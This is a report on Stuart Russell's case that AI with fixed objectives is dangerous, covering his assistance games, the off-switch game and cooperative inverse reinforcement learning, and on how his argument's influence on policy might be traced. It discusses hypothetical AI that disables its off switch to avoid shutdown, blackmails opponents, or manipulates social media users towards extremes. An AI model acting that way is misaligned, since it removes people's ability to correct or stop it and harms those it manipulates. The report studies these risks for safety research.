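# The Public Case Against Fixed-Objective AI: Stuart Russell's Argument for Machines Uncertain of Their Goals, and Its Influence on Policy

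## The idea in brief, and how to tell whether it had influence

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the founder of a research group there, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which the World Economic Forum's profile, *Stuart Russell*, describes as a widely used textbook. For more than a decade, he has argued that the field builds its machines on a mistaken principle. Developers usually give a system a goal and leave it to work out how to achieve it. Russell thinks this grows dangerous as systems become more capable, because nobody can write down everything people care about. He wants machines that stay unsure of what people want and keep learning it from them.

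The argument grew out of a mathematical model. Russell then presented it to the public in newspapers, a TED talk, his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and the BBC's Reith Lectures, which he gave in 2021 according to the Bennett School's *Stuart Russell*. He also presented it to the US Senate. Whether this changed policy is a separate question from whether Russell is right, and requires different evidence.

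### Objectives, preferences and the cat

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, and its objective is whatever its actions are meant to bring about. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the usual way of building agents the "standard model", in which people define the objective and the machine finds the actions that achieve it. The objective is normally mathematical. A route planner gets a destination and a cost function, such as minutes of driving, and searches for the path that minimises it. A reinforcement learning system gets a formula that scores each outcome, and learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest total score over time.

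An objective is fixed when the machine treats it as a complete and certain account of what people want. This is often harmless. Winning at chess has an exact definition, and a chess program can only move pieces. Russell gave a similar example in an October 2026 interview with The Information, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he described a robot that could only drive around a laboratory. People could safely tell it to go to the lift or fetch a visitor, because they could foresee most of what it might do. Fixed objectives become a problem when a machine has many more options and acts in the outside world.

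*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Russell's best-known illustration, which involves a household robot. In a slightly fuller version, a family tells the robot to put a nutritious dinner on the table when the fridge is empty and the cat is asleep on the sofa. If dinner is the robot's only objective, it cooks the cat. The robot works as designed, but the family left out something too obvious to mention, which is that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. They could add a rule against cooking cats, but it wouldn't protect the neighbour's rabbit. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that this included his food and family.

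The family's preferences are what they really care about, whether or not they have stated it. Russell defines these technically as preferences "among lotteries over complete futures". A complete future is one way the rest of history might go, and a lottery is a gamble that gives each of those futures some chance of happening. A person's preferences are the order in which they would rank the gambles. Nobody could write out such a ranking, which is a good part of Russell's point. The preferences are in people, and any objective typed into a machine is at best a partial copy of them.

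The assistance game is Russell's model of a machine built around that gap. It has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The robot begins with a probability for each hypothesis about those preferences and revises the probabilities as it watches what the human does. Commands, requests, choices, silences and the state of the house all count as evidence. The human knows the robot is watching, so may act in order to teach it. In the family's kitchen, the robot would take the request for dinner seriously while giving some probability to the hypothesis that the cat matters. A bowl with a name on it and a drawer of vet's bills would raise that probability, and the robot could also ask.

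Uncertainty alone would not save the cat. Russell grants that a machine with no prospect of learning more might as well average over its hypotheses about the objective, which gives it another definite objective. Its behaviour changes only if it can get more evidence about people's wishes while it works. The design therefore has two parts, uncertainty about the objective and a way to reduce that uncertainty, and popular retellings that mention only the first are incomplete.

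### Two claims that can come apart

Russell's argument consists of a diagnosis and a remedy. The diagnosis is that machines with fixed objectives are dangerous. In *If We Succeed* he writes that the standard model "is a mistake", because people describe their wishes imperfectly and a very competent machine will pursue what they wrote down. It may also act in advance to stop anyone from interfering. In his account, the machine doesn't have to become conscious or form plans of its own to be dangerous. The remedy is that machines should serve human preferences while being uncertain what those preferences are, which Russell condenses into three principles in *Human Compatible*.

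Many people could accept Russell's diagnosis but reject his remedy. *The Specification Trap* (2025) comes close to doing so. It shares the worry about fixed targets and calls Russell's approach a real improvement on inferring a goal from behaviour, but it objects that the machine still optimises against a fixed model of human preferences, even though that model includes uncertainty. A machine can be unsure which utility function (a numerical score for every outcome) a person has while still assuming that the person has one. If the objection is right, it weakens the remedy but not the diagnosis. It perhaps even strengthens the diagnosis, since Russell's own design would then be a milder case of the fault he describes.

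The difficulties Russell lists make the machine he wants harder to build, but they don't make a fixed objective any safer. People act against their own preferences, so a machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. Different people want incompatible things. Preferences also change, and a machine might quietly steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

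The reverse combination is less common but coherent. A manufacturer might build robots that learn their owners' tastes because customers will pay for them, and have no opinion about losing control of AI. Russell expects commercial pressure of this kind, since a single robot that cooked the family cat could ruin the domestic-robot industry. Someone can also agree that badly chosen objectives cause mistakes like that, or bad recommendations, and still doubt that they make human loss of control "almost inevitable", as Russell claims for capable machines built on the standard model. The stronger claim needs further premises about how capable machines will become and how well people can correct them as they develop.

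### Fruitfulness, and why it usually means research

We can judge an idea by what it leads to, as well as by whether it is true. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), listed five characteristics of a good scientific theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A fruitful theory, in his sense, yields new research findings, either new phenomena or previously unnoticed relationships among known ones. He thought fruitfulness was a less standard criterion than the other four but especially important to the choices scientists make in practice.

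Kuhn's example of Copernicus suggests why. The Copernican system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. If Kepler and others had judged it by accuracy alone, Kuhn says, they would never have improved it, and it might have been forgotten. Scientists sometimes have to back a theory for other reasons before it has produced results, and one obvious possible reason is its promise of further discoveries.

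Kuhn judges a theory's fruitfulness by the research it produces, because the people choosing between theories are researchers. The assistance game has produced some research. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) modelled a robot that can disable its own off switch and concluded that suitable uncertainty about objectives "leads to safer designs". Russell cites later work on games with several humans and on robots that avoid disturbing things whose value they do not know. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) still draws on these models to argue that an assistant should preserve the channels through which a person can correct or stop it. It then extends the uncertainty from a person's preferences to the person's condition and reading of the situation. These are examples of technical uptake, which means that AI researchers use the idea in theorems, algorithms, experiments or systems. Technical uptake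 can happen even if no legislator has heard of the idea.

### The case for counting public influence separately

Russell's argument is also a proposal about what a society should build, and such a proposal can have a great deal of influence without producing a theorem. Kuhn's measure would not count any of that influence. For example, if a minister who used to think of AI risk as a matter of hackers now asks how a developer chose a system's objective, officials will put different questions to companies.

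Scholars of public policy have had a vocabulary for such effects since the 1970s, thanks largely to the sociologist Carol Weiss. Her 1979 paper, as AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises it, separates seven senses in which policymakers "use" research. Later writers boiled the list down. *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* traces the now-standard trio from Weiss through the later scholars Pelz and Beyer:

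- Instrumental use applies research directly to a decision, such as adopting a programme or changing a rule.
- Conceptual use changes how someone understands an issue.
- Symbolic use lends authority to a position that someone already held.

Instrumental use seems to be the exception, though it is what most people picture. Weiss called it "wildly optimistic" to expect commissioned research to settle policy decisions, because that requires a well-defined choice, clear findings, good timing and no strong political interest on the other side. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives an estimate that evidence-based programmes made up less than 0.2 per cent of US nonmilitary discretionary spending in fiscal 2011. Weiss wrote in 1977, in a line Carrie Conaway quotes, that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves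 to problems". *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy* (2015) likewise found that, in the agencies it studied, officials who used research at all used it mainly for conceptual purposes.

A search limited to statutes that require assistance games would probably find nothing, and that would prove very little about whether Russell's argument had influence. He has never expected legislation to come first. In *If We Succeed* he writes that researchers must agree on design templates for beneficial AI before policymakers can have concrete guidance on what to regulate. Until they do, any influence the argument has on policy is likely to be mostly conceptual.

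The National Research Council warns that these categories blur in practice, that observers cannot see what officials are thinking, and that officials themselves probably cannot separate the categories sharply. A senator who quotes Russell may be learning from him, citing him to support a view they already held, or doing some of each.

### Persuasion is not proof

An idea's influence does not show that it has merit, because false ideas often persuade people too. Weiss, who did much to make conceptual influence respectable, wrote that many of the social science ideas that catch on are "partial, oversimplified, inadequate, or wrong", and that their slow spread may bring "endarkenment" as easily as enlightenment. Striking claims spread best, so the image of a king starving among golden dishes could help Russell's argument spread even if the argument is wrong.

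Critics made a related charge against Kuhn, that he had reduced scientific choice to "mob psychology". Part of his answer was that scientists' shared training gives them common standards, which make their collective judgement worth trusting. This defence does not work for Russell's public case, because newspaper readers and members of parliaments have no common training in decision theory, and most of them heard the argument from its most eloquent advocate. Their agreement is therefore almost no evidence that fixed objectives are dangerous, and even weaker evidence that uncertain ones are safe.

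Public influence is evidence that people outside the field could understand the argument and found in it a description of a problem they had been missing. It may also show that the argument opened up work in law, economics or philosophy, which is close to what Kuhn meant by fruitfulness, though in other disciplines. Reception, however enthusiastic, bears on whether the argument is true only when it includes scrutiny. If a philosopher tries hard to refute the argument and fails, or refutes only half of it, we learn something about the argument itself.

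### Four tests for a claim of influence

Crediting Russell with a law because it resembles something he said is often a mistake. Newson, King and colleagues (2018), in *Looking both ways*, reviewed 144 studies that tried to connect health research with policy and described why this is difficult. Research is usually one factor among many, policymakers tend to draw on a broad body of knowledge more than on any single work, and there is no control case to show what would have happened without the research. Studies that trace research forward to policy risk neglecting the other influences on a decision, while studies that trace policy back to its sources often cannot isolate any one work's share.

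Evaluators can partly determine whether an idea had influence through process tracing. They spell out each step by which a cause could have produced an effect, then look for the evidence each step should have left. Beach and Raimondo (2025), in *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*, used this method to find out whether a World Bank report had shaped the reform plans of an unnamed middle-income country. Their case provides a model for four tests.

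A claim of influence needs a **documented path** from the idea to the people who used it. For example, Russell might have helped write the text, testified to the committee, or been cited in the text. Beach and Raimondo interviewed the Bank's staff, who had met experts at a domestic think tank about once a month while both organizations were preparing reports. Such a path shows that there was an opportunity for influence, but not that anyone listened.

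A policy shows the influence of Russell's argument only if it contains something distinctive of that argument. A requirement that machines treat their goals as provisional would meet this test because little of the literature proposes it, whereas much of the literature says that AI should be safe. The World Bank evaluators looked for particular formulations and combinations of ideas.

To have influenced a policy, the argument must have come before it. BetterEvaluation classes this as a hoop test, meaning that failing it rules out a proposed cause but passing it doesn't confirm one.

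Ruling out a **likelier cause** usually takes the most work. Beach and Raimondo at first found signs that the think tank, rather than the Bank, was the source of the reforms. They then compared successive drafts and found that many of the ideas were missing from the think tank's earlier papers and had appeared first in the Bank's drafts, so the think tank was a second route for the Bank's influence.

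The historian Markku Hyrkkänen argues in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa* (1983) that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove. If proof means certainty, he is probably right. Beach and Raimondo, who never managed to interview the national officials, concluded only that the influence had "very probably" worked as they supposed. It seems right to aim for a similar judgment of probability in Russell's case.

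An invented example illustrates the tests. In 2024 a parliament passes an act on hospital software. The preamble quotes Russell on the dangers of superintelligence. Section 4 lets doctors override any system. Section 9 forbids triage software from treating its programmed goal as a full account of what a patient wants, and requires it to consult staff when the patient's wishes are unclear. Russell had testified in 2023 to the committee responsible for the act.

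The testimony is a documented route by which Russell's argument could have influenced any part of the act, but the case for influence is much stronger for Section 9 than for Section 4. Section 4 was already in a 2022 draft, before the testimony, so the testimony cannot explain it. Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, came early enough to have influenced it, but a power of override is not specific to Russell, and older rules on medical devices explain it better. Section 9 came after the testimony and closely matches his argument, but a medical ethics council had recommended similar wording in 2021. If the council's minutes cite *Human Compatible*, its recommendation is another route for Russell's influence, and the credit to him is fairly secure. If the council drew only on the law of informed consent, which has long required doctors to ask patients what they want, his influence on Section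 9 was perhaps only slight.

### Diagnosis, remedy or only the name

The tests don't establish what someone took from Russell's argument. Section 9 adopts his remedy, since it requires a machine to act on its uncertainty about what someone wants. If the act had instead required outside testing because no developer can specify a goal completely, it would have adopted his diagnosis with a different cure. The preamble takes only the name. This report classifies each later use of the argument, from book reviews to the OECD's definition of AI, as taking the remedy, the diagnosis or only the name. This classification is independent of Weiss's categories. For example, a legislature could use the diagnosis instrumentally, to justify a licensing rule, or symbolically, to decorate one it had already drafted.

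Terms spread much more easily than the arguments behind them, as Russell has seen with "alignment". In *Human-Compatible AI*, the editor Nathan Gardels reports that Russell objected to one of Gardels's essays as a strawman of what the term means to people who work on alignment. In the October 2026 interview, according to InternetUA, Russell said he had first used "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it, because people had come to think the solution was a machine that agreed with them perfectly and knew exactly what they wanted. He considers that goal unattainable, and a machine that was certain it had achieved it would again have a fixed objective.

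## 2014 to 2018: how a research idea was first put to the public

### Wiener's warning, and the part that fell away

Russell traces the problem to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described checkers programs that could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play. He warned that if we use a machine we cannot stop in time, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity that bankrupts its owner by making bottles no one will buy, and a machine trained on war games that wins on points but sacrifices the nation's survival.

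Wiener limited this to machines that act so fast, and so irrevocably, that people lack the information to intervene before the damage is complete. He advised that our understanding of machines should keep pace with their performance. His diagnosis resembles Russell's, but he did not propose Russell's remedy, which is to make the machine unsure of its purpose.

Russell shortened Wiener's warning as he reused it. In undated slides for a talk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that studies the risks of advanced AI, he kept the words about being unable to interfere and cut the explanation about speed. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) quoted only the part about the purpose. He then gave a different reason why people might fail to intervene: a machine with a goal has an incentive to disable its off switch. Faster human reactions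 would do little to prevent this, though they would help with the problem of speed that Wiener described.

### Two contributions to Edge

In November 2014 Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate one another, published *The Myth Of AI*, a conversation based on a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier argued that the fear of superintelligence resembled a religion. He thought it distracted people from the translators and others whose work AI systems use without paying them, and from devices such as killer drones, which are dangerous whoever or whatever controls them.

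Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, replied that the danger came from competent decision-making, not from machines becoming conscious or evil. He drew on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had appeared that year. The argument has two premises. The utility function that designers give a machine may not match human values, and a capable machine will try to continue existing and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

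He also included a mathematical argument that was missing from the TED talk. Suppose the world has *n* variables and the objective mentions only *k* of them. An optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so can slightly improve the *k* that count and the objective gives no weight to the rest. If a city tells a machine to minimise journey times, the machine can let noise, parking and pedestrian safety take any value. This is a better argument than the story of King Midas, who asked for the wrong thing, because the city asks for something it does want and the harm comes from what it left out.

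In a 2014 comment, Russell proposed changing the field's goal from "pure intelligence" to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He called this task the value alignment problem, a name he later regretted. The comment contains nothing about uncertainty, and a reader could easily have pictured a machine with the correct objective installed. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a notice from a Cambridge research centre that Russell advised, presented the comment as a call for researchers to rethink their goals.

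Russell proposed the remedy in his answer to Edge's annual question for 2015. He complained that AI, like economics, treats the utility function as supplied from outside, so nobody blames the machine when the function is wrong. He suggested inverse reinforcement learning, a technique he had worked on since the 1990s, in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. A robot that sees its owner make coffee learns that the owner values coffee, but does not adopt drinking coffee as its own goal. Russell would also make the machine averse to risk and give it "very broad priors", meaning that it starts by taking many hypotheses about human values seriously. It would then have a long conversation with us about what we want before doing anything serious.

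Risk aversion matters in this version. A machine might have no way of asking people about a new dam, and think they would probably be glad of it but might hate it. If it averages over the possibilities, it may build the dam, whereas a sufficiently risk-averse machine would hold back. The formal model that came a year later left out risk aversion and relied on the machine's prospects of learning more.

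### An open letter that asked for very little

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, announced an open letter on AI research that far more people heard about. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) lists coverage by the BBC, CNBC, The Telegraph and ten other outlets. The institute reports more than 8,000 signatures. The letter recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and summarizes the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

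*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), its technical counterpart, was a long list of research topics that included unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, computer security and the control of very capable systems. (Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Oxford, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the institute.) Russell's diagnosis comes up under "validity", the question of whether engineers have built the right system. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which repeatedly dumps out its dirt and cleans it up again. Even if engineers prove that a machine meets its specification, they cannot prove that the specification is a good one, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

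Russell and colleagues give much less space to the remedy. They say inverse reinforcement learning "may offer a viable approach" and list it among other possibilities, including systems designed not to resist being shut down. They do not propose that machines in general should be uncertain of their objectives.

The letter included little of this. A machine that "does what we want" could have a fixed objective that happens to be right, or could just obey orders. The signatures show that many people favoured research on safe and useful AI, but not that they accepted Russell's diagnosis. Few are likely to have had a view on the remedy, which the attached document barely described.

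### The employer, the employee and the robot

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the assistance game its first formal statement. Russell was one of the four authors, all of them at Berkeley. The paper starts from two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward function and adopt it as its own. The first is that a robot that learned from someone who wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself, which is easy to fix. The second, less obvious flaw is that the standard technique assumes people act as if no robot were there to learn, but anyone who wants a robot to make coffee would explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are.

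Formally, the game starts with a randomly chosen state of the world and a randomly chosen parameter, θ, which represents the human's preferences. Only the human sees θ, but both players know how probable each value was. At every step, both players observe the state, act, and see what the other did. Their shared reward depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

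Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot making paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1. But a robot that expects people simply to make what they like best will take two staples to mean that θ is below 0.5. It will act on the average, 0.25, and make ninety staples, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make fifty of each, worth 50. The person should therefore give up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later, and a robot that understands the game will expect this.

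Simulations supported the same conclusion. In a grid navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations. They learned best when they assumed the human was fairly competent but not perfect. The humans were simulated too, so the results show what ideal teachers would achieve, not how ordinary people behave.

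The two players have a precedent in economics, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer (the principal) designs incentives so that an employee (the agent) will serve the employer's interests. Employees have desires of their own, and the incentives must account for them. A firm that pays its sales staff by the contract, for example, may get many bad contracts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot has no desires of its own, so in AI the misalignment arises entirely because the human knows something the robot does not. They can therefore give both players the same payoff, which no employer can do. The human then has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming either behavior as a separate goal.

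*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* ends by returning to Wiener and suggesting that it is best "not to put a specific purpose into the machine at all". This is a little misleading, since the paper earlier gives the robot "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". The robot's general aim is fixed, and only the content of that aim is uncertain. *The Specification Trap* objects to the fixed part. Russell and his co-authors also concede that the best joint strategy is hard to compute and that nobody can program the human's half of it.

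### An argument about dates

The public dispute that autumn was instead about whether experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, his evidence was a single question that the field's main American scholarly society had put to 193 of its fellows. It asked when we would achieve superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the eighty fellows who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in ten to twenty-five years, 67.5 per cent said more than twenty-five years, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded, in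 the text that Woord's *The Era of AI* reproduces, that for 92.5 per cent of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, answered that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had himself replied "more than 25 years" when asked when superintelligence would arrive, which put him among the experts who supposedly saw no danger. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that, on Etzioni's own figures, 75 per cent of the fellows thought superintelligence would arrive at some point. Bostrom had asked about the danger, and more than half of the respondents among the hundred most cited AI researchers saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or very badly for humanity.

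Etzioni's response, dated 2 November, was conciliatory. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that all three of them wanted claims about risk to rest on data, and that all three thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom. He wrote that "time will tell" on their remaining differences.

Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument. Someone can believe that superintelligence is more than twenty-five years away without believing that it is safe, and Etzioni himself listed its potential risk among the "valid concerns" about AI. He fairly criticised Bostrom's evidence on timing, which included a survey of members of a Greek AI association. But the exchange did little for Russell's argument. Dafoe and Russell gave the diagnosis about a sentence near the end, where they locate the risk in an optimisation process more intelligent than "the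 humans who specified its objectives" and credit the point to Wiener. Etzioni did not respond to it. Neither side discussed machines that are uncertain of their objectives, although the Berkeley paper had been out for months.

### What Asilomar adopted

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California to agree on principles for AI. The institute reports that at least 90 per cent of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list. The first, as reproduced in Principus' *Asilomar Principles* (2019), sets the goal of AI research as "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence", which is close to the contrast Russell had drawn on Edge in 2014. You On AI's *Asilomar AI Principles* paraphrases the tenth, titled "Value Alignment", as the principle that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems should remain aligned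 with human values throughout their operation.

The participants thus adopted the term and the general worry that a machine's goals might diverge from ours. The tenth principle does not include Russell's diagnosis that the fault lies in giving machines fixed objectives. A developer who somehow wrote down the right objective and fixed it permanently would fully comply. The principle also omits his remedy of making machines uncertain of their goals, because a machine's goals can be aligned with ours without that uncertainty. If anything, the principle implies that designers can achieve the close match between machine and human values that Russell now thinks unattainable. One researcher who commented on it for the Future of Life Institute had a similar doubt and wanted to promise only that "we'll do our best". Another, Toby Walsh, wanted to delete "highly" from "highly autonomous", because he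 thought even systems with little autonomy should be aligned with human values.

Even the term may not have come from Russell alone. It could plausibly have reached Asilomar from him through Tegmark, his co-author and the president of the institute that convened the meeting. But when Russell and colleagues wrote of "aligning" the values of AI systems with ours, they put the word in quotation marks and cited two 2014 reports from MIRI, one of them called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. One can say at most that Russell helped make the term respectable among AI researchers.

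### Three principles on a TED stage

In a TED talk in April 2017, Russell presented the remedy to a general audience as three principles, which are recognisably the parts of the game. The shared payoff became the principle of altruism, under which the robot's only objective is to realise human values. The parameter that only the human can see became the principle of humility, under which the robot does not know what those values are. The robot's inferences from the human's actions became the third principle, under which it learns about values mainly by observing human choices. Russell reworded all three for his 2019 book.

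Russell's talk left out the employer, employee and teacher of the 2016 paper. In the talk, machines "will watch all of us", and people mostly go about their lives, leaving evidence of what they want. Russell also said that a robot must weigh everybody's preferences, which the paper had mentioned only as a possible extension. He called this probably the most difficult part. He joked about a digital assistant that delays the secretary-general's plane so that its owner can keep an anniversary dinner, and about a household robot that abandons its hungry owner because people in South Sudan need it more.

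Russell told the audience that a theorem shows such a robot to be "provably beneficial", and that its incentive to let someone switch it off depends directly on how uncertain it is about the objective. This result comes from the off-switch model, which he described as very simple and a first step. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked afterwards what would stop a superintelligent machine from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting itself. Russell replied that the machine ought to learn, and would become more certain only as it became more correct. That assumes it interprets the evidence properly; if it became certain of something false, it would no longer have a reason to accept correction.

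Russell's three principles for robots recalled Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which tell robots not to harm people, to obey them and to protect themselves, in that order of priority. Russell encouraged the comparison by saying that his first principle violates Asimov's law of self-preservation and by calling his next one "the second law". Anderson then asked whether one could reduce everything to a single hardwired law, that a robot complies whenever any human tries to switch it off. Russell called this "a terrible idea" and gave the example of a five-year-old riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The less rational the person, he said, the less willing the car should be to let that person switch it off.

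His answer shows how different the principles are from laws. Asimov's robots have orders to follow, whereas Russell's robot accepts being switched off, without being ordered to, when it calculates that the person probably knows better. A legislature could write Anderson's rule into a statute, and an inspector could test it by pressing the button. It is much harder to see how either would deal with a machine whose compliance depends on its own estimate of the person's judgment.

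Anderson was only one listener, but the publicity for the talk blurred the idea too. *Stuart Russell at TED 2017* (2017), a notice from Russell's own Center for Human-Compatible AI, used TED's phrase "robots with uncertainty" without saying what the robots are uncertain about. It then promised AI that solves problems "using common sense, altruism and other human values". That sounds like a machine equipped with good values, which someone who had heard of Asimov would already expect.

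Researchers meanwhile kept developing the part that the talk had left out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had made the game solvable in principle, but the number of actions the solver had to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible preferences. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. They also no longer had to assume that the human was perfectly rational. Russell was again a co-author. In the larger problems they could now solve, the human deliberately taught the robot, and the robot did better for the human because it recognised that it was being taught.

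## 2019: the argument of Human Compatible, step by step

*Human Compatible* expands the argument of Russell's TED talk to ten chapters. Three explain what intelligence is, three describe what could go wrong, and four propose a different way of building machines. Russell wrote for general readers but hoped the book would also make specialists rethink their basic assumptions. In it he gives his reasons for a claim he recalls making in November 2013, more than two years before the first paper on assistance games. He told an audience of mostly retired people at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London that superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in the future of humanity, bigger even than a visit from aliens.

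### From a definition to a loss of control

Russell begins with the meaning of "intelligent". We count people as intelligent when their actions are likely to achieve their objectives, and AI researchers adopted the same definition for machines. But machines have no objectives of their own, so people have to supply them. From there the diagnosis runs roughly like this:

1. People build machines to achieve objectives that people supply.
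2. Outside games and other artificial tasks, people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly.
3. The more capable a machine is, the more fully it achieves the objective it has, even where that objective departs from what people want.
4. A capable machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist interference, because correction or shutdown would leave the objective unachieved.
5. So the standard model fails as machines become more capable. Mistakes in the objective do more harm, and people are less able to put them right.

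Stating an objective completely is harder than it seems. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), uses the example of a self-driving car. Every journey carries some risk, so a car told to "reach the destination safely" would stay in the garage if it put safety strictly first. The designers must therefore decide how much risk to accept for the sake of progress, how far the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake to avoid shaking up its passenger.

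A badly specified objective can do more harm when the machine pursuing it is more capable. King Midas worded his wish badly, and he suffered because the god could grant it in full. If the god had been able to gild only one object a day, Midas would have lost a loaf of bread, noticed his mistake and changed his wish. Russell and Norvig make a similar point about chess. A machine that could act beyond the board might try to win by blackmailing its opponent, or by bribing spectators to rustle while the opponent is thinking. In a laboratory, researchers can reset a machine that has the wrong objective, correct the objective and try again. In a chapter that IEEE Spectrum adapted as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell says that we can neither anticipate nor prevent the harm once such machines operate on a global scale.

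Russell argues that a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even though it has no survival instinct. As he put it in a line that *The Off-Switch Game* repeats, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". People therefore can't count on being able to undo what they asked of a machine by switching it off. Russell compares this hope to stories about wishes, in which the third wish always undoes the first two.

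A robot that has a reason to resist being switched off won't necessarily do so. It must also understand that people might switch it off, have some means of stopping them, and expect the benefit to outweigh the trouble. An office coffee trolley probably meets none of these conditions. *The Off-Switch Game* adds a less obvious one. The robot must expect that a person might press the switch when doing so doesn't serve its objective. Otherwise, even a robot that is certain of its objective can safely leave the switch alone. But people make mistakes, and if the robot has the wrong objective, even a sensible person will press the switch when that objective would be better served by leaving the robot on.

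The argument also assumes that machines will become capable enough to meet these conditions. Russell defends this assumption with a story from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to trust eminent people who call something impossible, but it is hardly evidence that any particular breakthrough will come. Russell himself thought in 2019 that success in AI was quite unlikely within the next few years.

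### Social media as an early case

Russell thought the problem was already visible, before superintelligence, in the software that chooses what people see on social media. Companies typically have it maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what it presents. Russell says the software can do this better by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict than by learning what each user likes. He thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the software learns to push users towards extremes. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

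This can only happen if the software optimises over a long enough period. A recommender that picks the item a user is most likely to click on now gains nothing by changing the user, whereas one that maximises total clicks over a year might gain a good deal. Russell's later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, refers to the algorithms' "long-term objective". It also makes a more cautious claim about the results, that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism.

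The evidence that it happened is thin. The blogger Scott Alexander (2020), in *Book Review*, cited a study in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism. He also cited studies finding that YouTube's algorithm did not tend to radicalise viewers and might even do the opposite. He added that these studies covered only the then-current algorithm, and that some people thought older ones had been much worse.

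The example also fits the King Midas problem imperfectly. Midas regretted his wish, but a company that asks for clicks and gets them may be content, since most of the harm falls on other people. No step in the diagnosis depends on a claim about social media, but readers who accepted the diagnosis because of what they believed about Facebook had weaker grounds than they thought.

### What is standard about the standard model

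Russell introduces the name "standard model" after showing that AI shares its approach with several other fields. Control theorists, who design systems for jumbo jets and insulin pumps, minimise a cost function. Economists design policies to maximise utility, welfare or profit, and statisticians minimise the expected cost of prediction errors. Naming the approach helps his argument by making researchers aware of an assumption they seldom noticed, which they can then reject. It also directs his criticism at the approach itself rather than at a few careless engineers.

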